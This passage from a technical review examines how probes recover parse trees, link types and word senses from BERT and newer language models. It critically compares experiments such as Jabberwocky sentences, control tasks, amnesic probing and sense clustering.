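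Two of their baselines ignore the words. One links each word to the next in a chain, a baseline Hewitt and Manning also used. The other, the majority baseline, uses one fixed tree for each sentence length, built from the pairs of positions most often linked in the training data. Other baselines apply the probes to vectors without context, such as fixed FastText word vectors with BERT's position vectors attached.

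BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 all did worse on nonsense words. With the perceptron probe, their scores fell by an average of 15.4 UUAS points, though BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of the FastText baseline. With the structural probe, BERT's lead over the majority baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 obtained by joining each word to its neighbour.

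BERT's lead over the majority baseline thus shrank by 53%, but its correlation fell by only 0.041, since the baseline scores the same on both sets of sentences. The percentage is high because BERT led by only 0.078 on ordinary text. The baseline is a fixed tree that ignores the words, and it came so close to BERT that this correlation is a poor measure of how much grammar the vectors contain.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning to find trees, and that researchers should not cite the probes as evidence about syntax. Their paper makes no claim about how well BERT itself represents syntax, because the weakness may lie in the probes. To test BERT fairly, they would also have had to train the probes on nonsense, and they had too few pseudowords for that.

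Lost meaning may not explain the whole drop, either. BERT's tokenizer probably splits most pseudowords into pieces. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece's vector, whereas Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of all the pieces. A later piece may contain the ending that marks a plural or a past tense. Attention can carry that information to the first piece, but nobody has checked how much gets lost.

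Because the nouns and verbs in those sentences mean nothing, the 20.4 points are good evidence that BERT's vectors contain some grammar, but they don't show how much. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell point out that five words can form only 125 trees if links have no direction or type, and some of these trees are far more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 link types in their treebank raises the number to over a billion.

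### Controlled sentences

Diego-Simón and colleagues kept real words and varied the structure instead. They trained probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two newer left-to-right models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, again using the English Web Treebank. They then generated 80,000 sentences from templates and checked how often the predicted tree linked a subject to its verb.

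| Sentence type | Example | What it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Fillers | The mouse quickly and silently moves | Words between subject and verb |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | Words and competing nouns between subject and verb |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Depth of the innermost clause, with its subject and verb adjacent |
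| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth, with a constant distance between subject and verb |

The bias towards nearby words was strong. In sentences with fillers, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same bias appeared in the treebank sentences.

Depth also lowered the probes' accuracy. The innermost clause of a centre-embedded sentence, such as "the fox protects", always has its subject next to its verb, yet the probes missed this link more often as the nesting grew. Raw distances between the untransformed embeddings did just as well there. In the treebank, too, the probes lost their advantage over raw distances at a depth of ten links. Distance between words in the sentence matters more than depth when the two conflict. Within one centre-embedded sentence, the probes recover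 the inner links better than the outer ones because the inner words are closer together.

Even a single prepositional phrase could cause errors in the polar probe, which extends the structural probe to also identify the types of links between words. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet", and to miss the link between "cabinet" and its preposition. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT-large, where attention runs in both directions.

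The polar probe made more of these errors when the nearer noun had the same number as the subject. For example, "The mouse by the cat moves" was harder than "The mouse by the cats moves", where only "mouse" fits the verb. This counts against the idea that the probe only measures word distance, which is the same in both sentences. The vectors evidently contain information about agreement, and the probe picks it up, though often too weakly to avoid linking the verb to the nearer noun.

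The words' predictability had little effect. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured it by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it, and inferred that probes should work better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep links. This need not contradict the Jabberwocky result, because an unexpected real word still has a familiar meaning and part of speech, while a pseudoword has neither. Surprisal also suits left-to-right models better than BERT, which uses the words on both sides.

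The probes still clearly beat raw distances and word positions. Diego-Simón and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the errors. Links between adjacent words dominate the training data, which may bias $B$ towards them. The models may encode syntax in a curved form that no matrix can straighten, or they may get some sentences wrong. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Training a probe on sentences with many links between distant words would test the first.

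### The same matrix with different training

The perceptron probe comes from an earlier paper, *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020), in which Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues asked why a probe should differ from an ordinary parser of the same size. They trained both on the last layer of multilingual BERT in nine languages, using the same distance function and an equally simple matrix, so only the loss differed.

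The parser had a higher UUAS than the structural probe in seven of the nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had a higher distance correlation in all nine. Each probe did better on the measure closest to its own training loss. Hall Maudslay and colleagues then took each probe's predicted tree and recalculated the distance between every pair of words as the number of links between them. This reduced the average difference in correlation to 0.0006, with the parser slightly higher.

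Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively prefer UUAS, because researchers understand it better and nobody has explained why the correlation should matter more. One reviewer objected that a probe trained with a loss built around trees can no longer show whether BERT's vectors form trees on their own. They reply that the structural probe learns from the same trees, converted into distances. That is true, but the reviewer has a point about geometry, because testing the claim that tree distance matches squared distance throughout a sentence requires a probe that tests all pairs of words. UUAS better measures how many links one can recover, and on that measure the original structural probe underestimates BERT.

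White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, changed the distance function instead. If $x=\|B(h_i-h_j)\|^2$ is the structural probe's squared distance, their most successful version uses

$$2-2e^{-x/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale. This is the squared distance that results from a radial-basis function, or RBF, kernel. It grows with $x$ but levels off at 2. The number of adjustable entries in $B$ stays the same. On multilingual BERT, the RBF probe raised UUAS in all six languages they tested, for example from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. The distance correlation rose in three languages and fell in the other three, including English.

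White and colleagues take the gains to mean that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, but the result doesn't show this. For a given $B$, the new distance increases with $x$, so it ranks the pairs of words in the same order as the linear structural probe with that $B$. The spanning tree depends only on this order, so the RBF probe and the linear probe find the same tree when they use the same $B$. The gain must therefore come from training, which arrived at a better $B$.

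The likely reason is that the new distance can't exceed 2, so it can't match larger tree distances. White and colleagues note that training then concentrates on pairs of nearby words. The perceptron loss likewise improved UUAS but lowered the correlation. White and colleagues also point out that their formula looks like BERT's attention formula if all transformed vectors have length 1, although an attention head transforms the two words with different matrices.

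The size of the gain is also uncertain. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the probe from its description and designed their own version. It raised UUAS from 66.65 to 69.71 on the last layer of BERT-base, but only from 60.10 to 60.77 on BERT-large.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do by memorizing a label for each word. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing each word and remembering its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

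The test used ELMo's vectors, not BERT's. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the network could have reached its score largely by memorizing words. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

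The control for grammatical links randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words with one matrix, reached 89.0% on real links and 82.4% on the control. A network with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on real links and 93.0% on the control, so it learned the meaningless rules slightly better than the grammar.

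Selectivity can also change how layers compare. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better tagging accuracy than its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher. The first layer may have scored better on accuracy only because a probe can identify words more easily there.

Control tasks have their own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has the same label everywhere in a control task, so the best solution is pure memorization. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, though the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. A vector that identifies its word already contains everything needed to look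 up that word's random label, so a high control score can come from vectors that identify words clearly as well as from a powerful probe.

The control has to match the shortcut that the probe is suspected of using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes two newer models and assigns random labels by position in a chain of reasoning steps, because position is the suspected shortcut. White and colleagues consider Hewitt and Liang's method unsuitable for the structural probe, since it labels single words while the probe reconstructs the tree of a whole sentence. The best available control is to train the same probe on vectors from an untrained network, as Hewitt and Manning did with their random projection of ELMo's word vectors.

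### Reading the type of link from angles

Tree distances are the same in "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". The polar probe, from *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, distinguishes the two sentences by the angles between links. For each pair of linked words, it multiplies the difference of their vectors by a matrix $B$. Training adjusts $B$ to bring the cosine between two of the resulting vectors close to 1 when their links have the same type and close to 0 when the types differ. The angular loss for each pair of links is the squared error of their cosine. The total loss is the structural probe's distance loss plus 10 times the angular loss.

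Averaging the arrows of each type in the training data gives a typical arrow for subjects, one for objects, and so on. For a new link, the probe picks the type whose typical arrow has the largest absolute cosine with the link's arrow. The sign of the cosine shows which of the two words is the head.

A test on 10,000 new links compared cosines between links of the same type with those between links of different types. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% if every same-type cosine is higher than every different-type one. The polar probe scored 95%, the untransformed embeddings 80% and the structural probe 74%. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%, so the probe's matrix didn't create the angles by itself.

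The 80% figure suggests that part of the result comes from parts of speech. Nouns lie near other nouns and verbs near other verbs, so the arrow from a verb to a noun has a typical direction before any training. But the polar probe's arrows for subjects and objects point in clearly different directions, even though both are usually nouns attached to verbs.

The strictest score counts a link as correct only if the probe identifies the two words it connects, its direction and its type. BERT-large scored 70.2% at layer 16, compared with 62.9% for Llama 2 and 60.6% for Mistral 7B.

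The polar probe cannot represent both tree distances and link types exactly. In "the small brown dog", both adjectives have the same type of link to "dog". If all links of one type had the same direction and a length of 1, "small" and "brown" would land on the same point, although their tree distance is 2. In a Pythagorean embedding, the two links are perpendicular, so they cannot share a direction. The probe's good scores show that BERT's vectors can still represent both distances and types approximately.

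### Whether BERT uses what a probe can read

A probe can find a property in BERT's vectors even if BERT doesn't use it. The property could be a by-product of other information, and a probe trained on human annotations would still detect it. To show that BERT uses a property, researchers have to change the vectors and measure the effect on its predictions.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed information about properties such as part of speech from BERT-base's last-layer vectors. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the vectors, then projected the vectors to remove the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT's output layer to predict words from the resulting vectors. As a control, they removed the same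 number of random directions.

They ran the experiment with the target word visible and with it masked, as in BERT's training. The masked results were as follows, with all figures except the number of directions in percent:

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | After random removal | After removing the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
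| Dependency type | 820 | 11.4 | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Detailed part of speech | 675 | 13.2 | 78.3 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| Broad part of speech | 240 | 31.8 | 84.4 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| Type of name | 95 | 86.1 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 59.3 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 58.5 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 57.3 | 56.2 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but BERT hardly uses. A linear probe found the start of a phrase with 85.5% accuracy, yet removing that information lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by less than one point. When the target word was visible, removing it improved predictions slightly. Earlier layers may still use phrase boundaries, since removing them there did some harm when the target word was masked, most of all around layers 5 to 7.

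Broad part of speech is the clearest example of the opposite. Removing it lowered accuracy by over 20 points more than removing random directions did. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. On determiners such as "the", it fell from 82.29% to 16.64%, and BERT often predicted nouns and verbs in their place.

The result for dependency types, the property closest to parse trees, is inconclusive. Elazar and colleagues count 820 removed directions, more than BERT-base's 768 dimensions, so nothing useful remained, and accuracy fell to 4.7% for both the removal and the random control. With the target word visible, they removed 738 directions, and accuracy fell from 94.12% to 7.05%, against 12.31% for the control. This five-point difference is weak support for their conclusion that dependency information is important for word prediction, because both procedures nearly destroyed the vectors.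 The method also removes information about the type of a word's link to its head, not the distances between words, so it doesn't test the tree geometry directly.

Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, tested this by moving BERT's vectors towards a different parse tree. They used sentences with two possible structures, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", where the missing word is "were" if the woman saw both and "was" if "the dog" begins a new clause. Tucker and colleagues adjusted the vectors from one layer of a BERT-large model by gradient descent, with the probe held fixed, until the probe's output matched one of the two trees as closely as possible. They then passed the altered vectors through the remaining layers and measured how the probabilities of singular and plural verbs changed.

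In 243 sentences of this kind, altering the vectors with distance probes shifted BERT's predictions in the expected direction. A distance probe with three layers instead of a single matrix had the strongest effects. At BERT's layers 4 to 21, plural verbs were more probable when the vectors were altered towards the plural tree than towards the singular tree. A second set of 60 sentences, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", gave similar results. The blank takes an adverb such as "immediately" in one tree and a new subject such as "she" in the other. At layers 5 to 19, altering the vectors towards either tree with the three-layer probe made the kind of word that fits that tree more likely. Altering the vectors with the depth probe, which predicts each word's distance from the root, had no consistent effect.

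Comparing the two trees is a good control because arbitrary damage to the vectors would not push the predictions in opposite directions. In the first set, however, the probe may partly recognize the plural tree by plural features, and gradient descent could then have added those features directly. The adverb sentences are less open to this objection, and together the two sets are the best evidence here that BERT uses something like tree distance when it predicts words. The results also complicate the advice to keep probes simple, because the three-layer probe steered BERT better than the linear one, even though extra layers made probes less selective in Hewitt and Liang's tests.

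Tucker and colleagues found no such effect in a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. They asked "Who was desperate?" about sentences like "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", where the answer depends on the parse. Probes recovered trees from this model well, and the altered vectors contained the intended trees. But the model's answers depended more on which layer they altered than on which tree they chose.

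Pérez-Mayos, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evolution of Syntactic Information Encoded by BERT's Contextualized Representations*, fine-tuned BERT-base on six tasks and trained new structural probes as fine-tuning progressed. UUAS rose when the task was parsing and fell markedly when it was part-of-speech tagging. Labelling who did what to whom lowered it by around 12 points early on, while question answering and paraphrase detection caused smaller losses. The tasks concerned with meaning largely preserved the trees, which Pérez-Mayos and colleagues take as a sign that syntax matters for those tasks. But fine-tuning may leave information in place that the task doesn't need, as it seems to have done in the question-answering model that Tucker and colleagues tested.

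## Word senses that appear as clusters

Many words have several dictionary meanings, or senses. BERT gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, so Coenen and colleagues asked whether the vectors for the same sense lie close together. They drew maps on which a word's senses form separate clusters, then looked for the same separation in the full 768 dimensions. Later work confirms that different senses tend to occupy different regions, but gives much less evidence that empty space separates them.

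### The map of "die"

Coenen and colleagues built an interactive tool that uses sentences from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles. A user enters a word and chooses a layer of BERT-base. The tool finds 1,000 sentences that contain the word, runs them through the model and takes the word's context embedding in each sentence from that layer. It then uses UMAP, which can distort larger distances, to map the 1,000 vectors in two dimensions. The public version is called Context Atlas.

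The map of "die" has three distinct clusters: the verb meaning to stop living, the singular of "dice", and the German article "die". The verb cluster is also ordered, from sentences about one person's death to sentences about many deaths. Dictionaries don't divide the verb this way, so the map seems to show a finer distinction than they do.

Coenen and colleagues wrote the labels on this map by hand, after seeing where the points fell. Context Atlas automatically labels each small area of the map with words that many sentences there share, printing as many as fit without overlapping. Neither method uses sense labels for the individual sentences, so nobody can count how many points are in the wrong cluster.

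Clusters in the public tool's other maps may form for several reasons. "Walk" splits into noun and verb, and "class" splits into social classes, school classes, class-action lawsuits and equivalence classes in mathematics. The clusters for "class" appear at the first layer, after a single round of attention. Coenen and colleagues conjecture that the senses of "class" occur among very different words. If so, the clusters could form because attention mixes information from neighbouring words into each "class" vector, whether or not BERT represents the word's sense. The German "die" is an extreme case, because most of the words around it are also German.

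The layer that shows the clearest clusters on a map may not be the one whose vectors best distinguish word senses. The clusters are often more separate in BERT's middle layers than in its last ones, but the sense classifier that Coenen and colleagues built did best on the last layer.

Researchers can avoid UMAP's distortions by looking for clusters before they plot the data. *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement* (2026) does this for "run" in 768 dimensions and finds groups that roughly match running a program, running for exercise and running for office. But it uses k-means, which divides any set of points into as many groups as the researcher asks for, in this case three, even if there are no gaps between the groups.

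### Choosing the nearest sense

Coenen and colleagues measured what the maps suggested using word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing the right dictionary sense for a word in a sentence. They used SemCor, a collection of texts in which annotators marked each word's sense according to WordNet, a large lexical database. For each of SemCor's 33,362 senses, they averaged the BERT-base embeddings of its occurrences to get a centroid. They then assigned each new occurrence of a word to whichever of that word's senses had the nearest centroid.

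This classifier scored an F1 of 71.1, compared with 70.1 for the same procedure with ELMo's vectors and 64.8 for always choosing a word's most common sense, regardless of the sentence. Coenen and colleagues call the result a strong signal that context embeddings represent word senses. The 6.3-point lead over the most common sense supports that claim, but the one-point lead over ELMo, reported without any estimate of error, is little evidence of an advantage specific to BERT.

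If a word never occurs in SemCor, the classifier has no centroids for it and falls back on the most common sense. Loureiro and Jorge (2019), in *Language Modelling Makes Sense*, show how often this happens with a similar classifier on BERT-large. Without the fallback, it was right in 72.4% of the cases it answered but only 65.7% of all cases, so it left about 9% unanswered. The fallback raised the second figure to about 73.5%, so the most common sense was right for roughly five in six of the unanswered cases.

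The fallback therefore inflates the score but not BERT's lead, because the baseline gives the same answers for those words. If the fallback also handles 9% of words for BERT-base, the lead is 6.9 points on the remaining words, compared with 6.3 on all words. Words with only one sense in SemCor dilute the comparison further, because the classifier has no alternatives to choose from.

The baseline of always choosing a word's most frequent sense scores high because most words have one sense that is far more frequent than the others. *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation with Gloss-Informed Biencoders* (2020) reports that many systems tend to choose that sense regardless of context. Its BERT-based system, which also uses dictionary definitions, beat the closest competitor by 15.6 F1 points on the less frequent senses, and almost all of its overall gain came from them. An overall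 F1 score can therefore hide large differences between systems on the less frequent senses, where context matters most.

*Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues, 2019) compared BERT-large with ELMo and with Flair, another model built from recurrent networks. It gave each test word the sense of its single nearest neighbour in the training data, measured by cosine. BERT's lead is larger when there are more training examples. The table shows F1 scores. For the last two tests, it uses the better of two training sets for BERT.

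| Test | Commonest sense | Flair | ELMo | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SensEval-2 | 54.8 | 65.3 | 67.6 | 76.1 |
| SensEval-3 | 59.0 | 68.8 | 70.7 | 78.6 |
| SemEval-2007, coarse senses | 70.9 | 78.7 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| SemEval-2007, fine senses | 48.4 | 45.9 | 52.6 | 59.8 |

SensEval-2 and SensEval-3 include their own training sentences for the test words, with an average of 11 and 33 examples per sense, compared with about seven in SemCor. On these two tests, BERT beat the baseline of always choosing the most common sense by around 20 points. It also beat ELMo by about eight points, which is much better evidence than the one-point margin that Coenen and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from using the larger BERT and joining the vectors of its last four layers.

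All these classifiers have an easier task because they consider only the senses of the word in question. Loureiro and Jorge also built centroids for every sense in WordNet, using related senses to fill the gaps in SemCor. Their classifier scored 73.8 when it was given the word and its part of speech, but 42.7 when it chose among all the senses in WordNet. BERT's vectors are good for distinguishing the senses of a word like "bank", but the nearest centroid among all the senses is wrong more than half the time.

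### A subspace for meaning

Coenen and colleagues also looked for a matrix for word senses, like Hewitt and Manning's for parse trees, that would bring together uses with the same sense and separate uses with different senses. Training lowered the average cosine similarity between different senses and raised it within the same sense. They limited both changes to 0.1 because, without the limit, the matrix only pushed well-separated clusters farther apart. They trained it on the 8,542 SemCor senses that belong to words with at least two senses, each seen at least twice.

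They then ran the nearest-centroid classifier on the transformed vectors. As a control, they did the same with random matrices of the same shape.

| Dimensions kept | Trained matrix | Random matrix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 71.26 | 70.74 | 0.52 |
| 512 | 71.52 | 70.51 | 1.01 |
| 256 | 71.29 | 69.92 | 1.37 |
| 128 | 71.21 | 69.56 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 70.19 | 68.00 | 2.19 |
| 32 | 68.01 | 64.62 | 3.39 |
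| 16 | 65.34 | 61.01 | 4.33 |

With 128 dimensions, the trained matrix does as well as the original vectors. Coenen and colleagues take this as evidence that sense information lies in a lower-dimensional space. But the random matrix, whose directions were chosen without regard to meaning, loses only about a point and a half at that size.

Random projections roughly preserve distances, which is enough for the classifier because it only picks the nearest of a few centroids. At 128 dimensions, the typical error in a squared distance is 12.5%, which changes the classifier's answer only when two centroids are almost equally near. At 16 dimensions the typical error is 35%, and more answers change. When a word has only one sense in SemCor, or none, the answer doesn't depend on distances, so no projection changes it.

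It is fairer to compare scores by their lead over 64.8, the score that can be reached without any vectors. The original vectors lead by 6.3 points. At 128 dimensions the random matrix keeps 4.8 of those points, and at 64 it keeps 3.2 while the trained matrix keeps 5.4. At 32 dimensions the random matrix has lost the whole lead, and the trained one still has half of it. So training finds directions that are better than average for telling senses apart, and a few dozen of them carry much of the information. These results don't establish that there is a special subspace for meaning, because we would expect training with sense labels to beat random directions even if the information were spread fairly widely. The highest score in the table, 71.52, is the best of seven sizes on the test data, so its small advantage over the original vectors' 71.1 could be luck.

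### Are grammar and meaning at right angles?

Coenen and colleagues suggest that a vector's position encodes grammar and meaning in separate, perpendicular subspaces. They compared their semantic matrix $A$ with Hewitt and Manning's syntactic matrix $B$ by multiplying one by the transpose of the other and computing the singular values of the product. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along its main directions. The product's singular values fell to zero faster than those of $A$ or $B$ alone, and the researchers took this as a sign that the subspaces are perpendicular.

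This test can't support that conclusion. If the rows of $A$ were all perpendicular to the rows of $B$, the product $AB^\top$ would be zero everywhere, and so would its singular values. A faster decline is something else, and it occurs even when the two subspaces are identical. For example, let

$$A=B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&\tfrac12&0\\0&0&\tfrac14\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each matrix has singular values $1$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$. The singular values of $AB^\top$ are $1$, $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac1{16}$, which fall faster, though $A$ and $B$ keep the same directions.

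Coenen and colleagues also show the product in the other order, $A^\top B$, with the same result. If the matrices act on embeddings as $Ah$ and $Bh$, this product isn't informative, because rotating the output of $B$ changes the product but not the distances that $B$ produces.

A better test would measure how much of one subspace lies inside the other and compare that with chance. For two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the expected share is 128/768, or one sixth, so a fairly small overlap is normal. Only an overlap clearly below one sixth would suggest that BERT represents grammar and meaning separately.

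A probe can read two properties perfectly even when the directions that encode them are not at right angles. For example, if a vector's first coordinate encodes meaning and the sum of its first two encodes grammar, the directions are $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, which are only 45 degrees apart. The division into subspaces is still a conjecture, as Coenen and colleagues call it in their conclusion.

### Joining two sentences

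The paper's best evidence comes from an experiment that changes a word's context and measures how its vector moves. Coenen and colleagues took 25,096 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses. One pair contrasts "went to London", where the verb means moving from place to place, with "went prone on his stomach", where it means entering a state. The researchers joined the sentences in each pair with "and" and ran the result through BERT-base.

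The similarity ratio for a word in a sentence is its cosine similarity to the centroid of its own sense, divided by its similarity to the centroid of the other sense. A ratio below 1 means that the word lies closer to the wrong sense and counts as misclassified. Joining each sentence to one that used the word in the other sense lowered the average ratio at every layer. In the last layer, the average fell from 1.43 to 1.28, and the share of misclassified words rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence instead did not change the ratio.

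This experiment is stronger evidence than the "die" map. The original sentence stays the same, so any change in the word's vector must come from the added text. Coenen and colleagues predicted the direction of the change, measured it in all 768 dimensions and used sense labels that annotators had assigned long before. The random sentences show that extra length alone doesn't produce the effect. A map of existing sentences lacks these safeguards, and sentences that use a word in different senses also differ in topic, grammar and vocabulary.

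Each sense's centroid is the average over all its occurrences, apparently including the sentence being tested. If a sense occurs only once, that occurrence is its own centroid and can't be misclassified, so the 2.43% is probably too low. The other sense's centroid likewise includes the sentence that was joined on, so the word may have moved towards that particular sentence, with its topic and vocabulary, rather than towards the sense in general. Leaving both sentences out of the centroids would settle this.

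Coenen and colleagues conclude that BERT's tokens absorb meaning indiscriminately from all their neighbours. Their own control is evidence against "indiscriminately", because adding a random sentence did not push words towards the wrong sense. The second occurrence of the same word seems to matter, perhaps because attention links the two occurrences. Even with that second occurrence, nearly 92% of the words stayed closer to the right sense.

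When they repeated the measurement after applying their semantic matrix, misclassification fell to 2.27% for separate sentences and 7.31% for joined ones. They had trained the matrix on SemCor, the source of the test sentences, so a small improvement is unsurprising.

### Regions without gaps

*A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports that the model's embeddings "form distinct clusters corresponding to word senses". Wiedemann and colleagues, who wrote one of the two studies it cites, were more cautious. They drew t-SNE maps of six senses of "bank", coloured by the annotators' labels. Flair's vectors were scattered, ELMo's were slightly separated, and with BERT "some senses" formed clearly separable clusters. *Multi-Sense Embeddings for Language Models and Knowledge Distillation* (2025) goes further by running k-means on each token's last-layer embeddings and defining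 every cluster centre as a distinct sense.

A method can choose word senses correctly even when the senses don't form clusters. If one sense filled the left half of a single round cloud of points and another filled the right half, choosing the nearer centroid would give the correct sense for every point, even though there would be no gap between the halves. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) similarly distinguishes a property that a trained probe can decode from senses that separate in the model's geometry without any decoder.

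Yenicelik, Schmidt and Kilcher (2020), in *How does BERT capture semantics?*, used SemCor to test whether a linear classifier could separate a word's senses in BERT's last layer. They first reduced the vectors with PCA, so that the classifier couldn't succeed just because the space has so many dimensions. For the two most common senses of "was", "one" and "is", the classifier was right 80% of the time with 20 dimensions and 89% with 100. They balanced the senses, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time. The senses of even these very abstract words therefore occupy different regions.

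They then gave the vectors to five clustering algorithms without the sense labels. Unlike k-means, these algorithms don't need the number of clusters in advance. With default settings, none found distinct clusters. After 300 rounds of tuning, the best algorithm reached an adjusted Rand index of 0.457. This index compares two ways of grouping the same points, and is 0 on average for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. Yenicelik and colleagues required at least 0.7 to call the overlap with WordNet's senses significant. They conclude that the senses blend into one another without clear boundaries.

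The test used few words, and the best scores came after PCA had cut the vectors to 20 dimensions. In the classifier test, 20 dimensions kept only 44% of the variance, so the reduction could have removed a gap. Even so, 0.457 is a generous figure because it is the highest value the search produced.

A much larger test had a similar result. Mosolova, Candito and Ramisch (2026), in *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved*, took about 10,000 occurrences each of nouns, verbs and adjectives from SemCor, keeping the natural mix of words with one sense and words with several. They clustered each word's BERT embeddings, again letting the algorithms determine the number of clusters, and scored the result by B-cubed F1, which combines precision and recall. For each occurrence, precision is the share of occurrences in its cluster that have the same sense, and recall is the share of the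 word's occurrences with that sense that are in the same cluster.

Putting all uses of a word in one cluster is a strong baseline on this measure. If nine uses of a word have one sense and the tenth has another, a single cluster has perfect recall and a precision of $(9\times0.9+1\times0.1)/10=0.82$, which gives an F1 of 90%. Across all words, the single-cluster baseline scored 73.6. Clustering BERT-base and BERT-large embeddings scored between 70.2 and 71.1, even though Mosolova and colleagues had picked the best layer for each model. BERT-large beat the baseline only for verbs, which have the most senses, by 65.8 to 65.7.

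Adding 150 unlabelled sentences per word from Wikibooks brought the score on the final test set to 74.0, just below the baseline's 74.4. Mosolova and colleagues beat the baseline overall only by using Wiktionary. Their best system, which scored 76.0, used it to fine-tune BERT, link examples of the same sense and set the number of clusters. Without a dictionary, the algorithms split many words that have only one sense into several clusters. This is consistent with the classifier results, because a classifier is given labelled examples of each sense and doesn't have to discover how many senses there are.

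Some words divide into senses more neatly than others. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (2021) finds that BERT's embeddings reflect how many senses a word has and how easily its uses separate into them, even after controlling for word frequency and part of speech. "Die" is a very favourable example because its three meanings are unrelated. "Newspaper" is harder. In *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models* (2021), clusters of BERT-large embeddings separated the newspaper as an organisation from the newspaper as a physical object, but split uses that referred to its content, a third traditional sense, between the two.

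### Topic, grammar and position

When the nearest neighbour has the wrong sense, the two sentences often have something else in common. Wiedemann and colleagues examined such errors by hand. In one case, the nearest neighbour of a sentence about guns along a river bank was a sentence about a marine taking cover behind a grass bank. WordNet lists these as different senses of "bank", but both sentences are about soldiers, and the senses are close enough that a speaker might use either.

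A word's nearest neighbour can also be a different part of speech, as with the verb "balloon", which was closest to a noun. When Wiedemann and colleagues allowed only neighbours with the same part of speech, the score rose from 81.1 to 85.2 on the coarse-grained SemEval test and from 59.8 to 61.4 on the fine-grained one.

At least one of the errors counted against BERT seems to be a labelling mistake. The test sentence says that a building company doesn't have much of a "land bank", and its nearest neighbour mentions another company's "prime land bank". Both seem to mean a stock of land for building, but the annotators labelled the second one a financial institution, so the classifier's answer counts as wrong. Wiedemann and colleagues instead list this as a case where shared vocabulary misled the classifier.

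The clusters that Yenicelik and colleagues found for "arms" also don't match its dictionary senses. One contained uses that mean weapons. The other three contained, respectively, handcuffed arms, arms in a loving embrace, and the robotic arms of a space shuttle. Yenicelik and colleagues describe all three as a person's arms and say they differ in sentiment (scared, loving and confident). Topic explains the differences at least as well, since the examples come from a police scene, a romance and a space mission. The main text includes only one sample sentence per cluster, which is too little to decide between sentiment and topic.

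A word's context seems to affect its vector more than its number of senses does. *Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) compares the same word in two phrases that are paraphrases of each other, so its meaning should be the same in both. The last-layer vectors were very similar, even for words with dozens of senses. When the phrases were not paraphrases, cosine similarities centred on 0.5, and the number of senses again made little difference. If dictionary senses were the main influence on the vectors, words with many senses should have had noticeably lower similarities in these phrases than words with one.

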